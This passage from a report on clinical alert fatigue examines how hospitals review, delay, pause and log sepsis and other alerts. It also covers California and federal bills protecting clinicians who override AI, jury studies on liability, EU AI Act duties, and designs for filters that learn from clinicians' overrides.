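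About half of Mayo's interruptions came from alerts with a regulatory or compliance purpose, such as prompts to plan a patient's discharge. A hospital might not be allowed to disable these alerts even if they fail the rule, but it could still change when they appear or who gets them.

Reviewing alerts by hand is slow. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to automate part of the work at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. According to *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (Govern, 2024), the team trained a model on two years of data to predict when users would dismiss an alert. They then turned its predictions into readable rules. One rule was that users are less likely to accept a breast cancer screening alert if the patient is in hospice care, which suggests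 excluding those patients from the alert.

The method produced 1,727 suggestions. Of these, 76 matched changes that Vanderbilt's staff later made by hand, and clinicians supported another 20 in interviews. These 96 suggestions would have removed 9.3% of nearly 3 million alerts, or roughly 380 a day.

That is a large reduction in alerts from few changes. But the 96 are only about one in 18 of the suggestions, so a hospital that automatically applied every suggestion would be making many changes that nobody had confirmed. A model trained on dismissals learns what staff ignore, which may include warnings they shouldn't ignore. The reduction was also calculated from past data. According to Govern, the alerts could be cut "while maintaining patient safety", but a study of the effects on patient care was still only being considered.

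### Delaying an alarm instead of turning it off

The best evidence that a hospital can safely remove most of its alarms comes from bedside monitors at Stanford's children's hospital. In *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2024) studied a pediatric intensive care unit and a ward for children with heart disease. They counted alarms for four weeks before reprogramming the monitors, four weeks immediately afterwards, and four weeks two years later. Each count covered about 2,000 days of monitoring.

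According to Philips (2026), which sells patient monitors, the hospital added time delays and extra conditions to the alarms for low blood oxygen, and changed the thresholds for breathing rate and for a type of extra heartbeat. A delay works because many drops in the oxygen reading last only a few seconds, for instance when a child moves and the sensor slips. A monitor could wait 30 seconds before sounding an alarm when oxygen is slightly low, but sound it immediately when oxygen is dangerously low.

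Small changes to alarm settings can greatly reduce the number of alarms. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* applied different settings to 44,900 hours of stored oxygen readings from 962 patients. Lowering the limit from 90% to 88% and lengthening the delay from 15 to 25 seconds cut the alarm rate by 62%.

At Stanford, the median number of alarms per day of monitoring fell by 75% in intensive care and by 82% on the heart ward, and the reduction lasted for two years. Nurses said they could respond to alarms better, but families did not report better sleep. Emergency calls, urgent transfers and resuscitations did not increase in either unit.

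The safety result is encouraging but limited evidence, because such emergencies are rare. If a unit normally has four resuscitations in four weeks and the new settings cause two more, the study would probably not detect the harm, since chance alone could easily produce the same rise. The new settings still seem safer than disabling the alarms, because a child whose oxygen stays low will eventually set one off.

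AI alerts could use a similar delay. The software could wait for two high scores in a row before sending a message, unless the first was very high. With a score every 15 minutes, this would delay some true alerts by 15 minutes. The hospital could use its stored scores to estimate how many false alerts the delay would avoid. The hospital could also make an alert passive, so that it takes less time and attention to handle. The CONCERN score seems to have saved lives even though it did not interrupt anyone.

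### Alerts that stop without anyone noticing

Sometimes an alert stops working by accident. *Analysis of Clinical Decision Support System Malfunctions* (Wright et al., 2016) describes two cases at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to test thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. It stopped after another system changed the drug's internal code. The other alert, about testing children for lead, stopped after someone edited its rule by mistake.

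This is more dangerous than disabling an alert deliberately, because nobody puts a safeguard in its place. It is also harder to discover. Michigan's nurses complained about too many alerts, but staff rarely notice a missing one, and some may take its absence to mean the patient is fine.

An AI model can also keep producing scores after they have become unreliable, and a check that the software is running would not detect this. In *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Its performance dropped suddenly when the data came from new record-keeping software, which stored the same measurements slightly differently. They also mention Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza in the US and completely missed the swine flu pandemic.

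Mayo's method could find some silent failures because it flagged any alert whose frequency had at least doubled or halved. But the team reviewed the alerts with the most overrides first, and an alert that has stopped firing has no overrides. A gradual decline is also easy to miss. If an alert fires 10% less often each month, it will fire 72% less often after a year without its frequency ever halving from one month to the next. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier would reveal the decline.

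How long an alert must be silent before the hospital should worry depends on how often it normally fires. If alerts arrive independently and we expect *n* of them in some period, the chance of seeing none is *e*⁻ⁿ. An alert that fires twice a day on average will be silent for a whole three-day period only about once in 400 such periods, so the hospital should investigate a silence that long. For an alert that normally fires once a month, even three silent months happen by chance 5% of the time.

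For rare alerts, a test patient is better. The hospital invents a patient in a test copy of the record software, with values that should trigger the alert, and checks every week and after each software update that the alert appears. Staff should enter the test patient's drugs afresh each time, as a doctor would. A stored test record might have kept the old code for amiodarone and triggered the alert long after the alert had stopped working for new patients.

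### What two engineering standards require

Factories and refineries had this problem before hospitals did. Older control panels had limited space, so adding an alarm could mean removing another. Digital control systems let people add alarms with almost no effort, and operators were soon overwhelmed. Adding an alert to a hospital's record software is similarly easy.

ISA-18.2 is an American standard for managing alarms in process plants, and IEC 62682 is its international counterpart. They separate three ways of silencing an alarm, each with a rough equivalent in hospitals:

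| In a plant | How it works | In a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Shelving | An operator hides an alarm for a limited time, after which it returns automatically | A snooze on repeat sepsis alerts |
| Suppression by design | The system hides an alarm when it would be meaningless, such as low flow through a pump that is off | No deterioration messages for patients already in intensive care |
| Out of service | Staff remove an alarm, for example during repairs, under a written procedure | Michigan's pause |

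Shelving lets an operator who already knows about a problem silence its alarm for a limited time, so the alarm comes back if the operator forgets it. Operators can also see a list of shelved alarms, which helps the next shift. A hospital's snooze has a time limit too, but the software usually starts it automatically.

Taking an alarm out of service is more serious than silencing it temporarily, because it can stay off until someone remembers to restore it. Industrial plants therefore control this more tightly, requiring authorization, a written record and, for important alarms, another way to detect the danger in the meantime. A hospital that disables an alert for everyone should meet at least this standard.

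IEC 60601-1-8 covers alarms on medical electrical equipment such as bedside monitors. It distinguishes pausing an alarm for a limited time from turning it off indefinitely, and silencing only the sound from disabling the whole alarm. The equipment has to display these states with crossed-out symbols, using a dashed cross for a pause and a solid one for off. A nurse at the bedside can then tell whether a monitor is quiet because nothing has triggered an alarm or because the alarms are off.

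In most record software, a doctor who sees no sepsis alert can't tell whether the score is low, someone has snoozed the alert or the hospital has disabled the model. A short line in the patient list, such as "Sepsis alerts off until 23 April", would help. It would probably work best for a few weeks, since staff eventually stop noticing a permanent notice, as they do with alerts.

These standards were not written for AI alerts in patient records, and a hospital is only partly comparable to a plant. A plant operator can usually watch the equipment behind a shelved alarm in other ways. When a hospital disables a sepsis alert, hundreds of staff on several shifts lose a warning about patients they may not have met. The hospital therefore has to record its decision more clearly than a plant would.

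### The record a hospital should keep

The table gives an invented record for a hospital in a position like Michigan's.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Reason | Nurses on three COVID-19 wards can't respond to the number of sepsis alerts |
| Evidence | Alerts rose from 40 to 90 a day; in a review of 100, six patients had sepsis, against 12% last year |
| Scope | Pop-ups on those three wards only; the emergency department keeps them, and the model keeps storing scores everywhere |
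| Owner | Dr G, with Nurse H as deputy |
| Expiry date | 14 days from now; alerts return automatically unless Dr G renews the pause |
| Compensating safeguard | At the start of each shift, the nurse in charge checks the ten patients with the highest scores |
| Test for switching back on | At least 10% of 200 stored alerts are true, and no nurse would get more than two per shift |

The reason and the evidence should be separate because one can be sound when the other is weak. Six true alerts in 100 seems much worse than 12%, but with such a small sample the real share could be from about 3% to 12%, so the hospital can't be sure that the model has become less accurate. It does know that alerts have more than doubled and that nurses can't keep up, which is enough to justify a two-week pause but not permanent removal.

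Pausing the alert on only the three COVID-19 wards limits the harm if the decision is wrong and lets the hospital compare those wards with the rest. If delays in treating sepsis grow only on the three wards, the pause may be the cause, although those wards will also differ in other ways.

The alert needs a named owner because committees meet too rarely to watch it. The Mayo team found that responsibility for an alert had become unclear once it was in use, and concluded that each alert needs someone from clinical practice to remain responsible for it. A deputy is useful because the owner may fall ill or leave.

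The expiry date comes from shelving. Its main drawback is that the alerts could return on a bad night, so the software should warn the owner and the wards a day ahead. An ill-timed return still seems a smaller risk than leaving the alert off for years because nobody remembered it.

The safeguard should address the danger the alert was meant to catch, without burdening staff as much as the alert did. Checking ten patients per shift at 12 minutes each takes two hours, which might be too much on wards that are already overwhelmed. If so, the hospital could check five, or ask a sepsis nurse from outside the wards to do the checks. A reminder to "remain vigilant" is not a safeguard, since nobody can tell whether anyone has followed it.

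Stored scores make the last item possible because the software can use them to identify which alerts it would have sent during the pause, and reviewers can then look up what happened to those patients. If 24 of 200 such alerts were true, the underlying share of true alerts would probably be between 8% and 17%, so the hospital could be fairly confident that accuracy had not collapsed. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues recommend considering a silent run before using a model in a new clinical setting. A hospital full of COVID-19 patients in April 2020 was arguably a new setting for a model developed before the pandemic.

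If an alert keeps failing the test, the hospital should retire it, record the decision, and set a date to reconsider, perhaps a year later. By then a better version of the model may exist, or the hospital's patients may have changed enough for the alert's benefits to outweigh its burden.

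## Who has the authority to overrule an alert, and who answers for the result?

A hospital can keep using an alert that some of its nurses and doctors think is wrong about a particular patient. They need to know whether they can act on that judgment without risking their jobs, and who will be liable if the patient is harmed.

In 2026, California's legislature passed two bills on these questions. AB 2575 would have protected health workers who override AI, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30. The same day, he signed AB 1979, which requires hospitals and clinics to preserve clinicians' independent judgment.

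### What AB 2575 would have done

Assembly Member Liz Ortega introduced AB 2575 in February, with the California Nurses Association and the state's labor federation as co-sponsors. Legislators amended it nine times. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), had two main parts.

The first part of the bill barred employers from retaliating against staff who care directly for patients "based solely on" a decision to override or rely on an AI decision support system. A worker could complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law, who could investigate, order temporary relief in the meantime, and issue a citation.

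Under the second part, if a patient sued over harm from such a system, the companies that developed it and the hospital that deployed it could not escape liability by arguing that a health worker should have overridden it.

Earlier drafts also contained disclosure duties that legislators later dropped. The June version, California Legislature's *Health care services* (2026), would have let clinicians ask for a list of every decision support system in use, with a summary of how each one worked and how well it performed. SB 503, which Newsom did sign, requires developers to give similar documentation to hospitals, though not directly to nurses.

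### The nurses' case

Ortega said in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575* that nurses felt pushed to follow the software's output. When it was wrong, Ortega said, they were in a "double bind" because they would take the blame if they followed it and risk retaliation if they overrode it.

A nurse who receives a sepsis alert could be blamed whether they follow it or override it. If the nurse starts the sepsis protocol and unnecessary treatment harms the patient, the hospital can say that the nurse should have used professional judgment. If the nurse overrides the alert and the patient has sepsis, the log records that the nurse dismissed a correct warning. The nurse therefore bears the risk of errors that the hospital, which chose the model and the threshold, was better placed to reduce.

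Most sepsis alerts are false, so a nurse who examines the patient will usually be right to override, even if nurses are no better than the model at recognizing sepsis in general. If overriding is risky for the nurse and accepting is not, more patients will get tests and antibiotics they don't need.

The union also says overriding alerts is part of a nurse's job. Carmen Comsti of the California Nurses Association told Capitol Weekly that nurses have a duty to speak up when they believe something would not benefit a patient. She added that they often can't check an AI tool because they don't know what goes into it. The association's president calls nurses the "last line of defense" in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*.

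Neither Ortega nor the union said how many workers had been punished for overriding AI, so it is hard to say how common the problem is. Clinicians in many hospitals override most of their drug alerts, which suggests that few of them fear punishment for it. Pressure to follow an alert seems more likely when a manager monitors how clinicians respond, for instance because a regulator judges the hospital on its sepsis care.

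The case for letting nurses overrule a score may be stronger when the score affects staffing. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), the nurses' association complained about software that scores how much care patients need and assigns nurses' workloads. But the final bill covered only systems that aid decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment, so a nurse who objected to a staffing score might have had no claim under it.

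### The hospitals' case

The bill's opponents included both the California Medical Association and the California Hospital Association, so this was not simply a dispute between clinicians and managers. In a July letter to a Senate committee, published by the California Hospital Association (2026), the coalition argued that under the bill a hospital could not respond to a harmful override with discipline or peer review, in which clinicians examine a colleague's work. In August, the association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) warned of "unrestrained authority" to override "without review or supervision".

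This is a serious concern because some overrides are followed by harm, as in the intensive care study by Wong, Amato and colleagues. A right to override that nobody can review would protect careful nurses, but also a nurse who repeatedly dismisses true alerts without examining the patient. The hospital has to be able to step in before that nurse's next patient is harmed.

The commissioner's power to order temporary relief adds to the concern. If a hospital suspended a nurse after a dangerous override and the nurse complained, the commissioner could have ordered the hospital to take the nurse back before the investigation was finished.

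Hospitals might also respond to the legal risk by using fewer models, as the coalition warned, and patients would lose the benefit of any good model that was dropped. The coalition also cited an estimate that AI could reduce US health spending by 5 to 10%, but that estimate concerns wide adoption of AI, not the effect of a bill like this one. According to Capitol Weekly, the public health department estimated that the bill would cost it $1.8–3.6 million a year, and the Labor Commissioner's office estimated $3–7 million. Both estimates came before legislators removed the disclosure duties.

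### What the final text protected

The hospitals' objection fits the early drafts better than the final one. The April version banned retaliation based on an override, without the word "solely". Under the final version, workers still had to meet the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful professional would do, and follow their employer's written policies. An employer could present evidence that it had acted for another reason. But a policy that required workers to accept the software's output, or not to override it, would not count as a duty.

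The invented cases below show how these provisions would probably have worked together.

| What happened | Would the bill have protected the nurse? |
|---|---|
| The nurse examines the patient, records a sound reason and overrides. The patient has sepsis, and the hospital fires the nurse for overriding | Yes |
| The nurse overrides without seeing the patient, although hospital policy requires an examination within 30 minutes of an alert | Probably not, because the hospital could discipline the nurse for the missed examination |
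| Hospital policy says to start the sepsis protocol after every alert. The nurse finds no infection and doesn't start it | Probably yes, because the policy requires obedience to the software |
| The nurse follows a false alert after a proper examination, and the patient reacts badly to treatment | Yes, because the bill also covered reliance |

After the veto, the California Hospital Association's tracker, *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, still described the bill as banning adverse action "even when a patient is harmed". That description fits the first case but leaves out the second, which seems closer to the behaviour that worried hospitals.

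The hardest case is a nurse who examines the patient and overrules the alert for an honest reason that turns out to be poor. The hospital could discipline the nurse if the reasoning fell below the standard of care, but not merely for disagreeing with the software. Under the bill, the Labor Commissioner would have decided which of these was the hospital's real motive.

### The veto

According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), Newsom objected that the "solely based on" standard was impractical and that the commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. He also praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to them.

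The first objection is sound, because an employer can nearly always point to a second reason for firing someone, such as a late note or a missed check. A test that requires a sole reason would therefore protect few workers against a determined employer. But the Assembly's privacy committee added the sole-reason requirement in April as a concession to opponents, and it then became a ground for the veto.

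The bill's drafters had anticipated the second objection, so the final text said that the commissioner did not have to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care, and that any ruling would not determine a malpractice case. Still, it is hard to see how the commissioner could tell a genuine complaint about a nurse's care from a pretext without forming some view of that care. A future bill could send the medical question to the state's licensing boards, which already judge such matters, and leave the commissioner to decide only whether the employer had retaliated.

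### The law that Newsom signed

Starting January 1, 2027, California's AB 1979 will require health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to preserve a licensed provider's ability to exercise independent professional judgment when AI decision support informs a patient's care, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). It will also prohibit them from using AI to perform clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed people, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing them.

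This bill also drew objections from hospital groups, health plans and technology companies, which said its definition of AI could cover tools that were already regulated and widely used, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026).

AB 2575 would have let a nurse file a complaint, whereas AB 1979 puts a duty on the institution, which Sheppard says medical and other licensing boards enforce. A hospital that made overriding impossible would clearly risk breaking the law. A hospital that allowed overrides but punished them might also be failing to preserve independent judgment, but nobody has tested that argument yet, and a nurse who has lost a job would need a board or court to take it up.

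Another new law, SB 947, may help more narrowly. From July 1, 2027, employers may not discipline or dismiss a worker based on software output alone, Holland & Knight reports. A person has to support the decision with other evidence. A hospital that used software to score nurses on how often they override alerts would therefore probably need to review some of the overrides before punishing anyone.

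Unions were mostly pleased with the outcome. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills unions had campaigned for. But Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state's labor federation, said unions still had work to do on AI in health care and human oversight.

### The federal Right to Override Act

Senator Edward Markey introduced a similar bill in Congress on October 9, 2025, with Senator Richard Blumenthal as cosponsor. It would require health care facilities and health plans to give people a way to override AI recommendations, and would protect workers who use it. *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation Requiring Human Oversight of Health Care Decisions* (2025), published by his office, claims that clinicians are often unable to override AI or face sanctions for doing so, but gives no figures.

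The federal bill goes further than California's in some ways. According to a summary by Congress.wiki, employers would have to train staff and set up a committee drawn from several professions to oversee the tools. The health department would enforce the rules on using AI, and the Department of Labor would handle retaliation. The bill would also limit the sharing of data that identifies clinicians who overrode an alert, although lawyers could still obtain override logs for malpractice cases.

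As of May 2026, Congress.wiki listed no progress on the bill since Markey introduced it. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

### Who pays when nobody overrides a wrong output?

The liability provision of AB 2575 received less attention than the one on retaliation, but could have mattered as much. It concerned superseding cause, a later event that the law treats as breaking the causal link between a defendant's mistake and the harm.

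Suppose a model gives a septic patient a low score because of a software fault, the nurse relies on it, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that any competent nurse would have noticed the patient's condition and ignored the score. If the court accepts that the nurse's failure was a superseding cause, the developer owes nothing, even if the software was badly made.

AB 2575 would have ruled out that argument, but a developer could still have asked the jury to divide the blame. If the jury had put 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the hospital and its staff, the developer would have borne that 60%. The developer could also have shown that it took reasonable precautions, such as clearly disclosing the system's known limits. The bill would not have changed malpractice cases against individual licensed clinicians.

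California already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. After the veto, however, a developer can still argue that the nurse should have stopped the software.

How liability is divided affects how carefully companies design their alerts. If a clinician's failure to intervene can remove a developer's liability, the developer can easily protect itself by leaving the final decision to a human, even one who has thirty seconds and no way to check the score. Shared fault gives both the developer and the hospital a reason to make errors easier to catch.

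### How mock jurors judge a clinician who disagreed with AI

What clinicians expect from a jury can affect how they treat an alert, even though most will never face one. Michael Bernstein led the experiment on whether keeping AI results affects radiologists. He and other colleagues later studied potential jurors in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025).

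About 1,300 US adults read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the approximate share who sided with the patient.

| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
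| AI also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| AI found the problem | 73% | 79% |
| AI found the problem, and participants learned how often such findings are false | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had been right. When the AI made the same mistake, their judgment softened little, and those small differences could be due to chance.

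An earlier experiment also suggests that following AI can be legally safer. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When AI had recommended an unusual dose, they did not similarly favour a doctor who rejected it and gave the standard dose.

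A sepsis alert usually recommends standard care, so a doctor worried about being sued has a reason to accept it. This may help explain why the radiologists in the X-ray experiment deferred to AI somewhat more when the results would stay on file.

The same fear can lead a hospital to avoid the record altogether. In the brain bleed case, a correct AI finding on file raised support for the patient by about 17 percentage points compared with no AI, while a finding that AI had missed the bleed lowered it by about 6. If a jury treats a missing record like the absence of AI, keeping records hurts the defence on average once AI catches more than about a quarter of the bleeds that radiologists miss:

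6 / (17 + 6) ≈ 26%

Any model worth buying should do better than that. A more accurate model therefore gives a hospital's lawyers more reason to want its findings deleted, when patients need them kept. The lawyers could be wrong to want this if Freedman was right that a missing record looks like concealment.

In the last row of the table, participants who learned how often the AI's findings are false were much less likely to blame the radiologist for the missed brain bleed, though the effect was small for cancer. This suggests a better defence, in which a hospital keeps the positive predictive value of each alert alongside its log and can show a jury how often that alert was false at the time.

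Participants read a short description individually, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses on both sides and discuss the case with one another, which could weaken or strengthen the effect. In each of Bernstein's cases the patient had the disease, so the results don't show how jurors would treat a clinician who accepted a false alert and caused harm.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including a requirement that they be built so a person can override them. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if EU device rules require an outside body to assess it. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment, so a commercial sepsis model would normally be high-risk.

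| Duty | Who must meet it | What it would mean for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Developer | The system automatically records events throughout its life |
| Transparency (Article 13) | Developer | The hospital gets instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and how to interpret the score |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Developer, partly through measures the hospital takes | Staff can disregard, override or reverse the output, and the design helps them avoid relying on it too much |
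| Duties of deployers (Article 26) | Hospital | Trained people with real authority oversee the system; the hospital monitors it, and suspends it and tells the developer if it may be dangerous |

Hospitals must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Six months is short, since a patient may sue years later. The Act doesn't expressly require logs to record why a nurse dismissed an alert.

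Article 26 comes closest to what the California nurses wanted. A hospital that punished every override could hardly claim to have given its staff the authority to oversee the system. But the Act doesn't specifically protect nurses from being fired for overriding an alert, so they would have to rely mainly on national employment law.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. For most medical AI, including a typical sepsis model, they now start on August 2, 2028. That date covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, which are listed in Annex I of the Act and include medical devices. The duties start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Those include triaging emergency patients, so a tool that decides who is seen first in an emergency department seems to face the earlier date.

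In December 2025, the European Commission proposed separate changes to the device rules that would move medical devices to a part of Annex I where most of the high-risk duties don't apply directly.

### Can clinicians owe reasons and still be safe from reprisal?

When a clinician has to explain an override, the explanation becomes evidence that an employer or a patient's lawyer could use. If clinicians are punished for giving honest reasons, they will write stock phrases like "will monitor" and the record will become useless. But if nobody can ever use the record against them, the hospital can't deal with the few whose overrides are dangerous.

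The two aims are compatible if the hospital judges the decision to override separately from how the clinician handled it. The hospital should not discipline anyone merely for disagreeing with the software, or because the patient later turned out to be ill, but it should be able to act if a clinician didn't examine the patient, entered a false reason, or promised a blood test and never ordered it. Dr F, who wrote "will monitor" and ordered no tests, could then face questions about the missing tests. Dr E's entry would be a defence even if the patient bled.

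A blank or meaningless entry must also not protect a clinician more than a candid one. Otherwise a clinician who writes "pulse high from pain, will recheck" is more open to criticism from a reviewer than a colleague who types "x". For the most serious alerts, where the minimum record includes a written reason, the hospital should treat a missing reason as a failure in its own right, except in emergencies.

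Who reads the reasons also matters. The staff who maintain the alerts rarely need clinicians' names, since a complaint that an alert fires too early is equally useful from anyone. They could use a copy with the names removed, just as the federal bill would limit the sharing of data that identifies clinicians. A peer review committee could see the name when there is a specific concern about a patient's care.

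This arrangement can't protect a clinician from a lawsuit, because a court can usually obtain the patient's record. But writing down a specific reason at the time is probably better protection than recording none. Clinicians may not believe this until they see their hospital support someone who gave an honest reason and was wrong.

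## How should an AI system treat its own warnings when people ignore them or switch them off?

Developers can program software to detect when staff keep dismissing its alerts and to respond by withholding similar alerts, changing its recommendations, or sending the warning to someone else. The right response depends on why staff dismissed the alert, and the software usually lacks that information.

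### Filters that learn which alerts to withhold

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta et al., 2026) cites earlier models that predict which alerts clinicians will override. A hospital could use such a model to filter out alerts that staff would probably dismiss. Vanderbilt's project made similar predictions, but people decided which of the resulting suggestions to adopt. An automatic filter lacks that check, so it can withhold alerts that staff dismiss because of fatigue rather than good judgment.

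In a hypothetical ward, software generates 100 sepsis alerts a month about patients recovering from surgery, and ten are correct. A filter withholds any type of alert that staff override more than 90% of the time.

| | Rested staff | Tired staff | Filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| True alerts acted on (of 10) | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| False alerts acted on (of 90) | 10 | 3 | 0 |
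| Override rate | 82% | 94% | Nothing to measure |

The patients' danger stayed the same while the staff grew tired, but the clicks the filter learns from don't show which of the two changed. Tired staff missed seven of the ten true alerts each month. With the filter on, they miss all ten, and they can no longer give the responses that might have corrected it. The hospital's overall override rate may even fall because it no longer includes these alerts, and managers could take that as a success.

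At the University of Alabama at Birmingham, this filter would withhold every alert about a life-threatening allergic reaction, because clinicians there overrode nearly all of them. A safer filter would rely on facts about the patient, such as whether they have since taken the drug without trouble, rather than on how often staff override the alerts.

*Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) describes a filter that can withhold alerts about patients whom the UK's National Health Service monitors at home. It labels each piece of information by its source: a device, the patient, the medical record, or a language model's inference. The filter can't use an inference to withhold an alert unless a person has confirmed that inference, so a false, innocent explanation generated by a language model can't by itself suppress the alert for an emergency.

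In a simulation, the filter correctly withheld 82 of 98 false alarms. The simulation included only false alarms, so a filter that withheld everything would have scored 100%. The test therefore does not measure how often the filter would hide a real emergency, which matters more. The three researchers, two of whom work for the company YouDiagnose, present the result as a test of the design, not of its clinical performance.

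Software can also learn what clinicians usually do and alert them to exceptions. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012) trained models on the records of heart surgery patients to estimate how likely each test or drug order was, given the patient's condition. The software raised an alert when a decision was very unlikely. Experts judged between 25% and 66% of the alerts to be true, with the highest share among the most unusual decisions. This compares well with most sepsis alerts but, like the filter, the method misses dangers that most doctors neglect, because neglecting them is then the usual decision.

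### Using overrides to train the recommendations

A team led by Prabhjot Singh of the company Altitude (not Karandeep Singh of Michigan) proposes a more careful way to learn from overrides. They compare an override to the feedback that developers use to train language models, in which people say which of two answers they prefer. A doctor who rejects a recommendation and does something else has also expressed a preference, and the software can later access data on what happened to the patient.

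Their method has four main steps:

1. The software records the patient's condition, its recommendation, what the clinician did instead, and the later outcome.
2. It infers why the clinician disagreed, since clinicians don't label their overrides.
3. It estimates the clinician's skill with the treatment in question, as a number κ between 0 and 1.
4. It updates its estimate of which action is better, giving more weight to skilled clinicians.

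The second step determines what the software should learn from an override:

| Reason for the override | Example | What the software should update |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | The patient has stopped taking a drug, but the record doesn't show it | The information it collects |
| Judgment | An experienced doctor rejects a heart drug because the patient's potassium is high | The recommendation |
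| Workflow | The doctor has no time to explain the drug today | Nothing |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Its record of local rules |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug | Its estimate of the clinician's skill |

For the fourth step, let *R*(*r*) be the value of the recommended action and *R*(*a*) the value of what the clinician prefers. The method assumes that:

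P(clinician prefers *a*) = σ(β × [*R*(*a*) − *R*(*r*)]), where β = β₀ + β₁κ

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and it turns 0 into 50%. Suppose the recommendation is better by one unit, β₀ is 0.2 and β₁ is 4. A clinician with a skill of 0.9 would override it about 2% of the time, and one with a skill of 0.1 about 35% of the time. An override is therefore strong evidence that the recommendation is wrong if it comes from the skilled clinician, but only weak evidence if it comes from the unskilled one.

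Singh and colleagues designed this to prevent what they call suppression bias. In their example, 35 of 50 primary care clinicians override a recommendation to start a heart failure drug because they doubt their ability to manage it. Software that treated these overrides as evidence against the drug would stop recommending it, even though the clinicians needed training or support.

However low clinicians' skill, the formula never predicts that more than half of them will override the better option, so 35 overrides out of 50 would still count against the drug. The method works only if the second step correctly attributes these overrides to a lack of skill and keeps them out of the estimate of the drug's value.

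That seems hard to do reliably. None of the five reasons is fatigue, so the software could misclassify a tired doctor's click as a considered judgment. It could also attribute sound disagreement to a lack of skill, especially if it measured clinicians' skill partly by how often they agreed with it. Singh and colleagues have not yet published results that test the method. They also designed it for long-term illnesses, in which the same clinicians see the same patients repeatedly and the outcomes become visible. A sepsis alert gives the software much less information to learn from.

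### Three safeguards for a learned filter

A hospital that uses a learned filter should record in its audit log every alert the filter withholds, along with the score and the filter's version, because this evidence would otherwise be lost.

Someone who did not receive the alerts should also review a random sample of them against patients' charts. The filter should learn from these reviews because they depend on the patients' conditions rather than on how tired the staff were. Showing a few withheld alerts to the same staff would be a weaker test, since the staff would probably dismiss them again.

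If a reviewer checks a sample of 300 withheld alerts and finds none that were true, the share of true alerts among all withheld alerts could still be as high as about 1% (3 divided by 300, a standard rule of thumb for 95% confidence). If the filter withholds 5,000 alerts a month, up to about 50 of them could be true. That may be acceptable for warnings about nausea, but not for warnings about a fatal reaction.

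This is a good reason to exempt the most serious alerts from learned filtering. The hospital should choose the exemptions by how much harm a missed alert could do, not by how often staff override it, because a high override rate may be a symptom of the problem. The hospital can still reduce the number of these alerts with rules that a person has approved.

### AI Consult: warnings from a language model

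Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, responded to ignored alerts differently. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. In 2024, Penda gave them a tool called AI Consult, which used a language model to comment on a patient's notes when a clinician asked. The clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored its correct advice.

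Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025. OpenAI funded the study, and some of the researchers work there. The new version runs in the background, sending the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis. The model returns one of three colours:

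| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the clinician can ignore |
| Red | A possible danger to the patient | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge |

The red alert is only a soft stop, and yellow alerts can matter too. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy whose clinician, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate led Njeri to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

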